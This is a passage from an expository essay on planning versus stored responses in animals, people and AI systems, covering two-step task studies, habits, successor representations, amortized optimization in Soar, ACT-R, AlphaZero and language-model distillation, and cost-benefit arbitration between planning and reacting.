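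Akam and colleagues also showed that an agent can produce the planner's pattern of choices without planning. One of their simulated agents used model-free updates to learn a separate response to each combination of screen and result from the last trial, such as "after a win on blue, choose B". These stored responses make the agent switch after an unusual win, as a planner would, though it never predicts where B leads. On the simplified task, this agent also won more often than the ordinary model-free learner, so a heavily trained animal has an incentive to learn the same strategy. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task that prevents this strategy by occasionally reversing which screen each first choice usually leads to.

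Planners can also be mistaken for model-free learners. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) simulated planners with false beliefs about the task. Some believed that a particular character was unlucky and halved the value of whatever came after it. The standard analysis classed these agents as partly model-free, although they only planned. The researchers then gave 45 people a story about magic carpets or spaceships that explained why the unusual transitions happened. The median weight on planning was 0.76 in one group and 0.79 in the other, compared with 0.39 in the original experiment. But a later repetition of the magic-carpet version with 59 people again produced a mixture of the two strategies, so the question remains open.

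Confusion also can't explain everything people do when nobody has told them how the task works. Castro-Rodrigues and Akam (2022) gave 67 healthy volunteers a simplified version of the task without explaining its structure. At first their choices followed the model-free pattern, and after three sessions of 300 trials only 10 of the 67 showed clear signs of planning. Simulated planners with mistaken beliefs fitted these choices worse than the ordinary models did. Explaining the structure then greatly increased planning. Even in the first session, people had learned something about the transitions, but their first choices did not yet use it. They pressed the second key after about 400 milliseconds when the transition was the usual one and about 510 when it was unusual.

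The model-free pattern in these experiments isn't much like a habit. Castro-Rodrigues and Akam found that winning reinforced the preceding choice from the start of the first session, whereas a habit should need practice. Daw, Gershman and colleagues also found no significant drift towards habit over their 201 trials.

*Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) tested the match directly by giving the same people both tests. Ninety people did 200 trials of a two-step task for gold and silver coins. Then they learned that the container for one kind of coin was full, so more of those coins would be worthless, while every choice still cost them a cent. People who had planned more during training were better at withholding responses for the worthless coins ($p = .003$). The strength of their model-free learning made no detectable difference ($p =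 .945$). These results support the 2005 proposal's link between planning and goal-directed action, but not its claim that model-free learning is habit. However, 200 trials may have been too few to build habits of any strength, which could also explain why model-free learning made no detectable difference. As with the obsessive-compulsive patients, failing the test seems to reflect weak planning more than a strong stored response.

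### Habits without values

In 2019 Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed that habits need not contain values at all. On their account, an agent strengthens a response simply by making it, whatever happens next. A simple rule of this kind is

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha_H\left[c - H(s,a)\right]$$

where $H(s,a)$ is the strength of the habit of taking action $a$ in state $s$, $\alpha_H$ is its learning rate, and $c$ is 1 if the agent has just taken that action there and 0 if it took a different one. Reward does not appear anywhere in the rule.

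If the robot starts with no habit and $\alpha_H = 0.1$, twenty left turns in a row bring the strength of turning left to 0.88. After the cancellation, every further trip to the left makes the habit stronger, whereas the robot with stored values corrects itself through these wasted trips.

The habit can still lose to a planner if both have a say. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, adapt Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's formula for simulated people who move around a virtual home. Their program scores each action as

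$$U(a) = w_G\,\bar{Q}(a) + w_H\,H(a)$$

where $\bar{Q}(a)$ is the planner's value rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the weights $w_G$ and $w_H$ add up to 1. For the robot after the cancellation, $\bar{Q}$ is 0 for left and 0.6 for right. With equal weights, left scores 0.44 and right scores 0.30. The robot goes left even though its planner has taken the notice into account and correctly prefers right. It would need to put about 60% of the weight on planning to turn right. Bao and colleagues filled their agents' habit store from a list of 571 everyday habits and did not grow the habits by repetition, so their program illustrates the formula but doesn't test the theory.

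The two-step data may reflect such habits. Daw, Gershman and colleagues found a strong tendency to repeat the previous first choice whether or not it had been rewarded. This would happen if each repetition made the next more likely, although a reluctance to reconsider every few seconds might also produce it. If Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig are right, model-free values are distinct from habits and belong with planning, because both depend on reward.

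### Actions that run as a unit

An agent can also become inflexible by storing a sequence of actions and running it as a single unit. Dezfouli and Balleine argued in 2012 that habits are such sequences, and that a planner may still choose which one to run. *Navigation through the complex world* (Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues, 2023) explains that this saves effort because the planner only has to compare where whole sequences end and can ignore the steps between. Someone travelling to a conference decides whether to fly or drive before thinking about how to get to the airport, and someone plaiting hair repeats a practised routine without choosing each movement.

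Suppose the robot has stored "leave the bay, take the second aisle, turn left, lift the parcel, return" as a single unit. If the cancellation arrives before it sets off, it compares the outcomes of the two units and picks the one that ends at the right-hand shelf, which counts as goal-directed under the devaluation test. If the cancellation arrives when the robot is halfway down the aisle, it continues the sequence and turns left. The same robot, with the same stored units, therefore passes or fails the test depending on when the cancellation arrives.

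Action sequences also make results from the two-step task harder to interpret. A person who has stored two key presses as a unit and wins after making them may repeat the first press, even if the win followed an unusual transition. The analysis would count that choice as model-free, though the person might have chosen the whole unit for its outcome.

Mugan and colleagues point out that a cue can also trigger a sequence without planning, and that the behaviour would look much the same. They propose using brain activity at the moment of choice to tell the two apart. Planning should produce activity that represents the goal ahead, whereas a cued sequence should produce activity that represents the present situation, such as which side the animal has just come from.

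### A stored map of where actions lead

Some stored predictions survive a change of reward. The *successor representation* records how often the agent can expect to visit each state in future, with later visits counting for less:

$$M^{\pi}(s,\tilde{s}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}[s_{t+1} = \tilde{s}] \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right] \qquad V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{\tilde{s}} M^{\pi}(s,\tilde{s})\,R(\tilde{s})$$

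The agent starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$, and $\tilde{s}$ is any state it might visit. The term $\mathbb{1}[s_{t+1} = \tilde{s}]$ is 1 if the agent is in that state at step $t+1$ and 0 otherwise. To compute the value of $s$, the agent multiplies the expected visits to each state by that state's current reward and adds up the results. Carvalho and colleagues describe this representation as a compilation of the agent's model of transitions. The agent can learn the representation from experience, without simulating the future step by step, by using the same kind of prediction-error update as Q-learning with visits in place of rewards.

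A successor robot has stored where each corridor leads, so it can respond to the cancellation immediately. It multiplies the expected visit to the left-hand shelf by 0 instead of 10, and goes right. Now suppose that both orders are live but fallen boxes block the left corridor. A planner told of the blockage goes right at once. Telling the successor robot doesn't change its stored prediction that turning left leads to the shelf. With a learning rate of 0.1, its expected visit to the shelf falls from 1 to 0.9 and then 0.81 over the first two failed trips, and the value of left falls from 10 to 9 and then 8.1. It wastes five trips before it goes right, just as the robot with stored values did after the cancellation.

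A rat with such a representation would pass the devaluation test without planning. Passing therefore shows only that the agent combines some prediction of the outcome with that outcome's current value. An experimenter has to change the route to find out whether the agent also recomputes it.

### Planning-like behaviour from model-free training

In 2018 Wang and colleagues used a model-free method to train a recurrent network, which carries information between steps in its activity, on many rounds of the two-step task. They then froze its weights to stop further training. The network still adjusted its choices from trial to trial, following the planner's pattern, including the switch after an unusual win. It therefore learned in a different way from the model-free method that trained it.

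The pattern doesn't show how the network made its choices. It might have predicted where each option led, or relied on something like Akam and colleagues' stored responses to the last result. Another of their simulated agents also looked much like a planner, but it kept a running estimate of which second screen was better and had a fixed response to each estimate.

The robot can learn this kind of flexibility with a plain table of values if its state includes the order list. "At the junction, left order live" and "at the junction, left order cancelled" are then different states with separate values. After enough cancellations in training, the robot will have learned that turning right is better in the second state. When the notice arrives, it looks up that entry and turns right immediately, without planning or wasted trips. But if a new conveyor belt starts bringing the left-hand parcel to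 the packing desk, and nothing like that happened in training, the table has no entry that accounts for the belt.

Model-free training can also produce a component that a planner uses. Han and colleagues trained a simulated robot with a model-free method while it also learned to predict what it would see. One input to its action network was an "intention", a short list of numbers. When the robot acted habitually, it drew the intention without reference to any goal. When it had a goal, it searched for an intention whose predicted observations matched that goal and passed it to the same action network. The robot could therefore put its stored skills to a use it had not been trained for.

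### Which inferences fail

A system is trained model-free when training adjusts it using rewards, without consulting a model of the world. Such a system may still respond to a devaluation, either because its inputs include the change and it has learned what to do about it, or because it stores predictions of which states it will visit and looks up what those states are worth now. It may also be able to plan. The reinforcement stage of a language model's training is model-free in this sense, yet it can strengthen written reasoning that compares options by their consequences as readily as it strengthens a fixed answer.

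The behaviour alone also doesn't reveal the mechanism behind it. An agent may keep working for a worthless outcome because its stored value is out of date, because repetition alone has strengthened the response, or because it was already partway through a sequence of actions. Each cause needs a different remedy. More experience of the worthless outcome corrects the stored value, but it doesn't weaken a habit built by repetition, which requires practising a different response. A sequence already under way has to be interrupted.

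If an agent chooses by comparing stored values and its input doesn't reflect a change, it cannot respond to that change until new experience or further training alters the values. To apply this to a real system, we need to know what it stores, what it receives as input and which change is in question. We can't learn any of these from the name of the training method.

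## Amortization: how reasoning is turned into a stored policy

How an agent comes to store a response determines which features of the situation the response takes into account, and therefore which changes it will miss. The theory of amortization describes this in general terms, and three AI methods show it in detail: programs that turn solved problems into rules, game-playing programs that imitate their own search, and language models trained to answer without writing out their reasoning.

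### Solving each case, or training one function for all

Many tasks are families of similar problems. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, writes such a family as

$$y^{\star}(x) \in \arg\min_{y} f(y;x)$$

Here $x$ is the context, meaning whatever distinguishes one problem from the next, $y$ is a possible answer, and $f(y;x)$ is the score of that answer in that context. The best answer, $y^{\star}(x)$, is the one with the lowest score. For the warehouse robot, $x$ is the pair of parcel values, $y$ is left or right, and $f$ is the negative of the reward.

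An agent can search for the lowest cost each time a new $x$ arrives, as a planner does. Alternatively, it can train a function $\hat{y}_\theta(x)$, usually a network with weights $\theta$, that goes straight from the context to an answer. There are two common ways to train it:

$$\text{imitate solutions: } \min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left\|\hat{y}_\theta(x) - y^{\star}(x)\right\|^2 \qquad \text{reduce cost: } \min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\, f(\hat{y}_\theta(x);x)$$

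The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over contexts, weighted by how often each occurs in training, $p(x)$. The method on the left moves the function's answers towards known solutions, while the one on the right needs no solutions, only a way to score an answer. Both do the heavy computation in advance, which can make later answers much faster. In one of Amos's examples, a trained network took 0.4 milliseconds over a batch of 1,024 problems, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

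After training, the function may have no further contact with the objective $f$. Amos calls a model *fully amortized* if it produces its answer without access to $f$, and *semi-amortized* if it still consults $f$ along the way. A typical semi-amortized model starts from a stored guess and improves it in a few steps:

$$\hat{y}^{\,t} = \hat{y}^{\,t-1} - \alpha \nabla_y f(\hat{y}^{\,t-1};x)$$

Each step moves the answer a short distance, set by $\alpha$, in the direction that lowers the objective function fastest. If the objective function changes, the steps change too, but an answer that gets only two or three of them will stay close to the old guess. A fully amortized model responds only if $x$ contains some sign of the change and the model has been trained to use it. Amos notes that most policies in reinforcement learning are fully amortized because they have to run quickly.

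### Why rare cases come off worst

The *amortization gap* is the price of using one function for every case. It measures how much worse the function's answers are, on average, than answers worked out separately for each case:

$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[f(\hat{y}_\theta(x);x) - f(y^{\star}(x);x)\right]$$

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured the gap between a network's guess and the result of optimising that guess for each case. Their networks took a picture and inferred a short code from which a second network could have generated it. They optimised the guess for each picture separately and recorded the improvement. For handwritten digits, the gap was 1.34 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.4 bits) out of a total error of 2.77. For small photographs, which are harder, it was 37.47 out of 52.22. The rest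 of the error came from the limited form that any guess could take. A larger network only reduced the gap for digits to 1.11 nats. All the pictures came from the training set, so the gap existed even on familiar cases.

Stored policies handle rare cases worse because training optimises an average. Suppose the customer cancels the left-hand order on one trip in 1,000. A robot that always goes left earns 9.990 per trip on average and a perfect planner earns 9.996, so learning about cancellations adds only 0.006 per trip. A network with limited capacity or training will gain more from small improvements on common cases. But on the cancelled trip, the robot earns 0 when it could have earned 6. If cancellations later rise to 30% of trips, the same robot earns 7.0 per trip and the planner 8.8.

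A context that never occurs in training has no weight in the average. The network's answer there depends on how it extends what it learned from other contexts, and extra capacity can make that answer worse. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an overly flexible inference network can overfit its training set, so restricting it improves its answers on new cases.

Some errors would remain even with unlimited capacity and training, because the network lacks information it needs. In *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models*, Bayer, Soelch and colleagues (2021) studied networks that receive only part of the relevant information. Such a network must give the same answer to all the cases it can't tell apart, and that answer may suit none of them. In one of their examples, the right answers fall into two separate clusters, and the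 best shared answer lies in the empty space between them. They call this loss the *conditioning gap*. A robot that never receives the order list has this problem at the junction, where a live order and a cancelled one look identical.

### People also reuse their inferences

Experiments on human reasoning suggest that people save computation in a similar way. In 2014, Gershman and Goodman asked people a simple question about probabilities followed by a complex one. When the simple question was a component of the complex one, people's answers to the first predicted their answers to the second, and they answered the second faster.

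Dasgupta and colleagues found a related effect in three experiments published in 2018. People estimated the probabilities of objects in everyday scenes, and the structure of one question influenced their answer to the next only when the two questions were related. Results from a version with an extra mental load suggested that participants had kept a summary of the first inference rather than all the possibilities they had considered.

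Dasgupta and colleagues' 2020 theory goes further and predicts which errors people should make. Earlier results conflicted, with people giving too little weight to how likely something was beforehand in some experiments and too little to new evidence in others. On this theory, both errors arise because people learn a function from questions to answers, and its limited capacity goes mainly to the questions they meet most often. In a new experiment, changing the mix of questions shifted which of the two errors people made, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence that people's stored inferences are tuned to common cases. But the participants were judging probabilities, not working for rewards, so the results don't show that they had formed habits in the devaluation sense.

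### Direct and amortized optimization

Writers on AI alignment distinguish *direct optimization*, which solves each case as it arises, from *amortized optimization*, which uses a function learned beforehand. More time to decide improves direct optimization but not amortized optimization, which needs more training or better examples. Direct optimization can also reach an answer unlike any it has produced before, whereas amortized optimization depends on how well the learned function generalises. Some of these writers draw conclusions about safety from these differences.

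One objection is that looking up an answer and working it out are ends of a spectrum. The semi-amortized model above looks up its answer when it takes no improvement steps, and solves the problem almost from scratch when it takes thousands. Developers of language models can also choose when to use computation. They can train a model on a grader's scores until its first answer is usually good, or they can leave the model as it is, have it write a hundred answers and use the grader to pick one.

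A more serious difficulty is that the trained function might itself contain a search, since the definition of $\hat{y}_\theta(x)$ allows the weights to encode a procedure that compares options. This objection seems right about whole systems, and sorting them into direct and amortized would repeat the mistake of sorting whole actions into willed and habitual. But the distinction is still useful for a single step of a computation with a stated objective, because that step either compares options against the current objective or uses an earlier result.

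### Soar: turning a solved problem into a rule

Compilation is unusually easy to inspect in Soar, a general problem-solving program from the 1980s that researchers still use. Its long-term knowledge consists of if-then rules. When the rules don't determine what to do next, for instance because two moves seem equally good, Soar reaches an *impasse* and sets up a subgoal to resolve it. Within the subgoal, it may try each move on an internal copy of the problem and compare the results.

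*Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) describes how Soar builds a new rule, called a *chunk*, when the subgoal succeeds. The chunk's action is the subgoal's result, and its conditions are the facts Soar examined in its reasoning that already existed before the subgoal began. Soar then replaces the labels of particular objects with variables, so that the chunk also applies to other objects in the same arrangement. In a similar situation later, the chunk supplies the result at once, so no impasse occurs and Soar does not repeat the reasoning.

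Suppose the warehouse robot ran on Soar and had no rule for choosing between the two corridors. It would reach an impasse, compare the values 10 and 6, and store a chunk such as "if the left parcel is worth 10 and the right parcel 6, go left". This robot would pass the cancellation test, because the chunk no longer applies once the left parcel is worth 0, and the robot has to reason again. But if the reasoning never checked whether a conveyor belt was already bringing the left parcel to the packing desk, the chunk contains no condition about the belt, and the robot will make a pointless trip. Compilation didn't cause this mistake, since the original reasoning would have made it too.

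Learning greatly reduced the work Soar had to do. In the Eight Puzzle, a sliding-tile game, the 1986 report *Soar* says the program examined 20 board positions without learning, 15 with learning on, and 10 on a second attempt. Steier, Laird and colleagues (1987), in *Varieties of learning in Soar*, report that a version of Soar for configuring computers needed only a twentieth to a two-hundredth as many steps when it repeated a task. But learned rules don't always save time. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* found that turning reasoning into a rule could lose information in ways that made the rule take a great deal of computation to use. It presents a modified method whose rules provably never need more computation than the reasoning they replace.

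The puzzle also shows how a stored policy can lose the reason for an action. Soar chose its moves with a scoring function that estimated how close each position was to the goal. The chunks recorded which moves had scored best, so later runs followed the same path without using the function. The function was imperfect, and *Soar* notes that the chunks preserved its imperfections. Correcting the function afterwards would not change chunks that had already been stored.

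Laird and colleagues also switched off chunking for the part of the task where Soar could have learned a chunk for a whole operation, such as getting tile 5 into place. That chunk would have updated Soar's internal representation of the board directly, skipping the individual moves. With a physical puzzle, Soar would then have recorded the tile as being in place when nothing had moved.

### Chunks that are too general

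A chunk becomes too general when the reasoning relied on something that did not become one of the chunk's conditions. Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell analysed this problem in 1986, and Steier and colleagues summarise their account using the task of finding the highest number in a set. Soar compares each number with the highest so far and finishes when none are left, which it detects by reaching an impasse because no more rules apply. A correct chunk would have to include the reasons no more rules applied, but working these out can be computationally intractable, and the resulting chunk might be slower than the original reasoning. Soar therefore leaves them out. If the set was 3, 7 and 5, the chunk might record that 7 was higher than 3 and 5, but not that there were no other numbers. Given 3, 7, 5 and 9, it could then return 7.

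An over-general chunk also removes the opportunity to correct it. As *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) explains, the new rule bypasses the impasse and the reasoning that would have followed. Soar therefore applies the chunk even when reasoning through the problem again would produce the right answer.

The program's current manual page, Soar's *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, gives a test for this kind of error. A chunk is correct if switching it off, and letting the agent reason as it originally did, would produce exactly the same result. The manual also lists several ways in which a condition can go missing:

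- The reasoning depended on the absence of something from the subgoal's own temporary memory, which Soar has no general way to express as a condition of the chunk.
- A rule for preferring some options over others was doing part of the checking. By default, Soar assumes that such preferences affect only the speed of the search and leaves them out.
- The agent recalled a fact from long-term memory during the subgoal. Soar treats the recalled fact as local to the subgoal, so the chunk does not require it, and the fact may later change.

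If Soar chose between options at random, it builds no chunk at all, because the same reasoning might end differently next time.

Designers sometimes leave out a condition on purpose. A rule that an agent learns from instructions would be of little use if it worked only while someone was repeating them. The manual therefore suggests storing the instructions in memory and recalling them inside the subgoal, so that the chunk does not depend on them. It warns that the chunk will easily become over-general unless the reasoning also checks the features of the situation that the instructions refer to. Even with those checks, the chunk will still apply if the person who gave the instructions later withdraws them.

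### ACT-R: merging one rule with the next

ACT-R, a computer model of human thought, compiles in smaller pieces. It combines two rules that ran one after the other, along with any fact retrieved from memory between them, into a single rule. Suppose one rule makes the robot recall which side has the better parcel, and the next makes it turn towards that side. If the recalled fact is "left", the combined rule can be "at the junction, turn left". The fact about the parcels is now part of the action and is no longer retrieved, so this robot would fail the cancellation test even if its memory had been updated.

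ACT-R has two protections against hasty compilation. According to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, ACT-R must learn a rule several times before using it, whereas Soar uses a chunk after learning it once. Researchers modelling human learning in Soar had to add a similar delay. ACT-R also learns how useful each rule is separately from when the rule applies, as *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) describes. It can therefore come to choose other rules over one that keeps failing, but only after the failures have happened, just as the robot with stored values had to make wasted trips before correcting those values.

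*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* compares these mechanisms with today's language-model agents, many of which respond to failure by reflecting on it and trying again. It argues that this reproduces only part of Soar's method unless the agent also links the subproblem to the original task and compiles the solution into a reusable form. An agent that only saves a note about its mistake still has to read the note and reason about it next time.

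### Search, imitate, repeat

A network has no written list of conditions, so its compilation is harder to inspect. The best-understood examples come from board games. In 2017, Anthony, Tian and Barber gave the name *expert iteration* to a loop in which a network learns to imitate a search and the search then uses the improved network. They tested it on Hex. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, learned in much the same way.

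For each position, AlphaZero's network outputs a probability $p(a)$ for every move $a$ and an estimate $v$ of how the game will end. A tree search uses these outputs to decide which continuations to explore, running 800 simulations per move during training. The share of simulations that went through each move becomes a new set of probabilities, $\pi(a)$. When the game is over, with result $z$, training adjusts the network to reduce

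$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a) \log p(a)$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. Suppose the network gave a move a probability of 0.1 but 480 of the 800 simulations went through it. The target for that move is now 0.6, and the update raises the network's probability towards it. The next search starts from the better guess and can look further along promising lines.

The network learns only the target of 0.6 from that search about the move. The target does not include the reply that made the alternatives look bad, so the network does not learn the reason for preferring the move. Its preference instead depends on whichever features of the board description help predict the search result. Playing without search can be substantially weaker. For AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program that plays Go, DeepMind reported a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 for the network alone, on the Elo scale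 used in chess and Go.

In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a neural network to play chess without search. They took 10 million games and used Stockfish, a chess engine that relies on search, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. The network, which had 270 million weights, learned to predict these estimates and played whichever move it rated highest. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level, but only about 2,300 against other programs.

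The network's weaknesses came from missing information. Its input was only the current position, so it could not detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time, which allows a draw. Extra capacity could not fix this, because the input did not include the game's history. When several moves all had a nearly certain win, the network could also switch between them without making progress, because it had stored how good each move was but not a plan for finishing the game. In the online games, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move in such cases. Later in 2024, Monroe and Chalmers matched the network's strength with about a thirtieth of the computation by changing how their own network represented the board.

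A network that plays without a search program may still look ahead. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues examined a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to AlphaZero. On selected puzzles with one clearly best line, they could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. Disturbing the activity on that move's destination square also damaged the network's choice far more than disturbing most other squares. At least for those positions, training seems to have moved some of the search inside the network. That would be amortization without full compilation, because the network still does a version of the reasoning.

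### From written reasoning to direct answers

In 2024, Yu and colleagues at Meta applied the same idea to a language model's chain of thought. Their model answered each question many times using a slow method, such as rewriting the question first or reasoning step by step. They kept the answers on which most attempts agreed, deleted the intermediate text, and fine-tuned the model to answer directly. On a task of joining the last letters of several words, accuracy without intermediate text rose from 30% to 98%. On school mathematics problems, however, the direct answers remained far less accurate than step-by-step reasoning. Agreement is also only a rough test of correctness, because when most attempts share a mistake, the model is trained to repeat it.

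In the same year, Deng, Choi and Shieber removed the reasoning gradually. They started with a model that wrote out every step, deleted the first few tokens of the reasoning from the training examples, trained the model on what remained, and repeated this until only the answer was left. This taught GPT-2, a small model, to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. Ordinary training on questions and answers failed beyond four digits.

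In 2025, Bai and colleagues examined the internal workings of a model trained by this method. They found that much of the calculation remained after the written steps had disappeared. The model still computed products of pairs of digits, held them in its internal activity and retrieved them when needed. A direct answer can therefore come from a stored association or from reasoning that the model no longer writes down, and the model might handle an unusual question quite differently depending on which it uses.

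Unlike a chunk, this kind of distillation keeps the whole question as input, so it excludes no condition in advance. But training only makes the answer depend on features that changed the right answer in the training examples. If the robot were a language model and its order list never contained a cancellation during training, a model that used the list and one that ignored it would score equally well, so a cancellation could later appear in the list and have no effect.

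Developers can also remove an instruction while keeping the reasoning. In 2024, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI gave a model the text of a safety policy and had it reason about requests. They kept the examples that a grader judged to follow the policy well, then trained the model on them with the policy text removed. The model learned to recall the policy in its chain of thought. It still reasons about each request, but from a stored copy of the policy, much like the remembered instructions in Soar. If OpenAI revises the policy, the model will tend to keep applying the old version until someone retrains it or gives it the new text.

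## Arbitration: when a stored response is worth its errors

An agent that can both plan and use stored responses needs a way to choose between them, which researchers call *arbitration*. Whether it should plan depends on how often the stored response is wrong, how serious those mistakes are, and how much time and computation planning takes.

### The break-even point

Suppose planning takes time that costs the warehouse robot 1 unit of reward per trip. After the cancellation, each wrong trip to the left loses the 6 that the robot could have earned on the right. If the stored response is wrong on a fraction $p$ of trips, it loses $6p$ per trip on average. Planning on every trip is therefore better when

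$$6p > 1, \qquad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{1}{6}$$

With other numbers, the threshold is the cost of planning divided by the loss from a mistake.

A robot that learns from its mistakes soon corrects them. With a learning rate of 0.1, it wasted five trips before it switched to the right, losing 30 in total. Planning on every trip loses the same amount over 30 trips. So constant planning is better if cancellations come more often than once every 30 trips, and the stored response is better if they are rarer.

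This calculation assumes that the planner is always right, that planning always takes the same effort and that no mistake does lasting harm. It also assumes that the robot has stored values of 10 and 6 before every cancellation, which favours the stored response. After the five wasted trips, the stored value of going left is 5.90, just below the 6 for going right. If the customer then reinstates the order, the robot keeps going right and never learns that the parcel on the left is worth 10 again. It loses 4 on every trip from then on, much more than it would lose by planning.

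The calculation also leaves out the most attractive option, which is to plan only when something has changed and then store the new answer. This would reduce the robot's loss per cancellation from 30 to 1, but the robot would need to detect when its stored response had become wrong.

### Using the more certain estimate

The 2005 proposal by Daw and colleagues included a rule for arbitration. Each system estimates the value of an action and how uncertain that estimate is, and the agent uses the less uncertain estimate.

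Planning makes better use of limited experience, because a new fact affects all the planned values at once instead of step by step. But a real agent can't examine every possible future, so each step of the search adds some error that looking up a stored value would avoid.

In simulations, planning therefore gave the more certain estimates early in training. After long training with one lever and one food, the stored value became more certain for pressing the lever, which is two steps from the food, but planning's estimate remained more certain for the last step, entering the food tray. Rats behave somewhat like this. After long training, they keep pressing the lever for spoiled food but enter the tray less. The evidence that they enter the tray less is thin, since the effect was significant only when the researchers pooled several groups of rats.

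This rule accounts for errors in planning but not for the time planning takes. An agent that followed it would plan whenever planning was more certain, even if the choice hardly mattered.

### Better information against lost time

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, put a price on the delay. In their model, the habit system stores a range of possible values for each action, with a probability for each. Before acting, the agent considers how much it would gain by learning an action's true value, $q$. The information helps only if it changes the choice:

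$$\text{gain}(q) = \begin{cases} \bar{Q}_2 - q & \text{if the action looked best but } q < \bar{Q}_2 \\ q - \bar{Q}_1 & \text{if another action looked best but } q > \bar{Q}_1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\bar{Q}_1$ and $\bar{Q}_2$ are the average stored values of the best and second-best actions. Averaging the gain over all possible values of $q$ gives the *value of perfect information*. The agent plans if this value exceeds $\bar{R}\tau$, where $\bar{R}$ is the reward it usually earns per unit of time and $\tau$ is the time planning takes.

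If the robot usually earns 10 per trip and planning takes a tenth as long as a trip, the robot gives up 1 by planning. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the left-hand parcel is worthless. If the parcel is worthless, finding out would gain the robot 6, so the information is worth $0.1 \times 6 = 0.6$ and the robot doesn't plan. At 20% the information is worth 1.2 and the robot plans. The threshold is one in six, as before, but $p$ is now the robot's own estimate of how likely its stored response is to be wrong.

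Keramati and colleagues simulated a devaluation test after 40 or 240 training trials. After 40 trials, the simulated rat was still planning, so it reacted to the devaluation at once. In the 240-trial version, it had stopped planning after about 100 trials, so it kept pressing the lever. It eventually started planning again because the test delivered no food. Its average reward fell, so it gave up less reward by taking time to plan. The stored values of its two actions also drew closer together, which made information about them more useful.

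The model also predicts that rats with two equally good levers will keep planning, since a small error in either stored value could change which lever seems better. If one lever's reward were much better, a habit should form. The uncertainty rule does not make this second prediction, because it ignores how the other actions compare.

Response times fit the idea that practice reduces planning. Rats in a maze often pause at a junction and look from one path to the other, and they do this less after long training. In an experiment by Pessiglione and colleagues, people responded slowly while working out a rule, sped up once they knew it, and slowed again when the rule was reversed. The movement always took about the same time, so the extra time went into choosing.

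### Raising the stakes

If every reward were five times larger, a wrong trip would reduce the robot's reward by 30, and planning would be worthwhile once the stored response was wrong more than one time in thirty. People who weigh the benefits of planning against the effort it takes should therefore plan more when more is at stake, provided that planning improves their choices.

The standard two-step task cannot test this alone, because planning barely increases earnings in it. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describe a version they designed in which planning does increase earnings. Each trial begins with one of two pairs of spaceships. In both pairs, one ship always flies to the first planet and the other to the second, and the planets' rewards drift over time. Someone who has just found treasure with a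 ship from one pair can use that knowledge when choosing from the other pair only by considering where the ships go. Among 184 people, those who planned more earned more, with a correlation of 0.55. In the original task, the correlation was 0.10 among 197 people, which could easily be chance.

Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, then varied the stakes. A cue at the start of each trial showed people whether its rewards would be multiplied by five. People planned more when the stakes were high in the new task, but not in the original one. They seem to have learned whether planning was worth the effort in the task they were doing, rather than simply thinking harder whenever they saw a large reward.

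Multiplying the rewards makes neither system more accurate, so the uncertainty rule doesn't explain this result. Kool and colleagues make the same objection to the model of Keramati and colleagues. That model seems easier to repair, because multiplying the rewards on one trial also multiplies the potential gain from better information on that trial.

High stakes don't always help people overcome automatic responses. In *High stakes slow responding, but do not help overcome Pavlovian biases*, Algermissen and den Ouden studied the tendency to act when a reward is possible and to hold back when a punishment is. Their 55 participants responded more slowly when the stakes were high but were no better at overcoming this tendency. In *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, people planned more as the task grew more complex, but fell back on model-free learning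 when it was both complex and uncertain. This may be reasonable, since planning is less reliable then, but it means that people can stop planning in the situations they understand least.

These experiments show that planning increases and decreases roughly in line with a cost-benefit calculation. They don't show what decides whether to plan, and *Hierarchical Action Control* argues that it is still unknown whether the brain has an arbitrator.

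### A switch that learns when to plan

Engineers can build an arbitrator and test it directly. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) combined a fast reactive policy with a slower planner and trained an arbitrator to switch between them. The reactive policy was a group of four networks trained to imitate the planner on half of the tasks, so the other half were unfamiliar to it. The planner had a perfect model of the world and could make short, medium or long plans. Each action took one unit of time, and each step of planning added half a unit.

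The switch received an uncertainty score from the four networks, the distance to the goal and its own previous choice, along with the recent history of all three. It did not receive the full state of the world, because it might then have failed on unfamiliar tasks as the reactive policy did. It learned by trial and error to reach the goal as quickly as possible.

| Task | Time with learned switch | Time with best fixed strategy | Time when always reacting | Reactive share of the switch's choices |
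|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | 24.3 | 44.7 (medium plans) | 133.0 | 44% |
| Finding a key and opening a door | 25.1 | 27.2 (medium plans) | 135.2 | 24% |
| Moving a robot arm around obstacles | 12.2 | 30.0 (long plans) | 132.4 | 77% |
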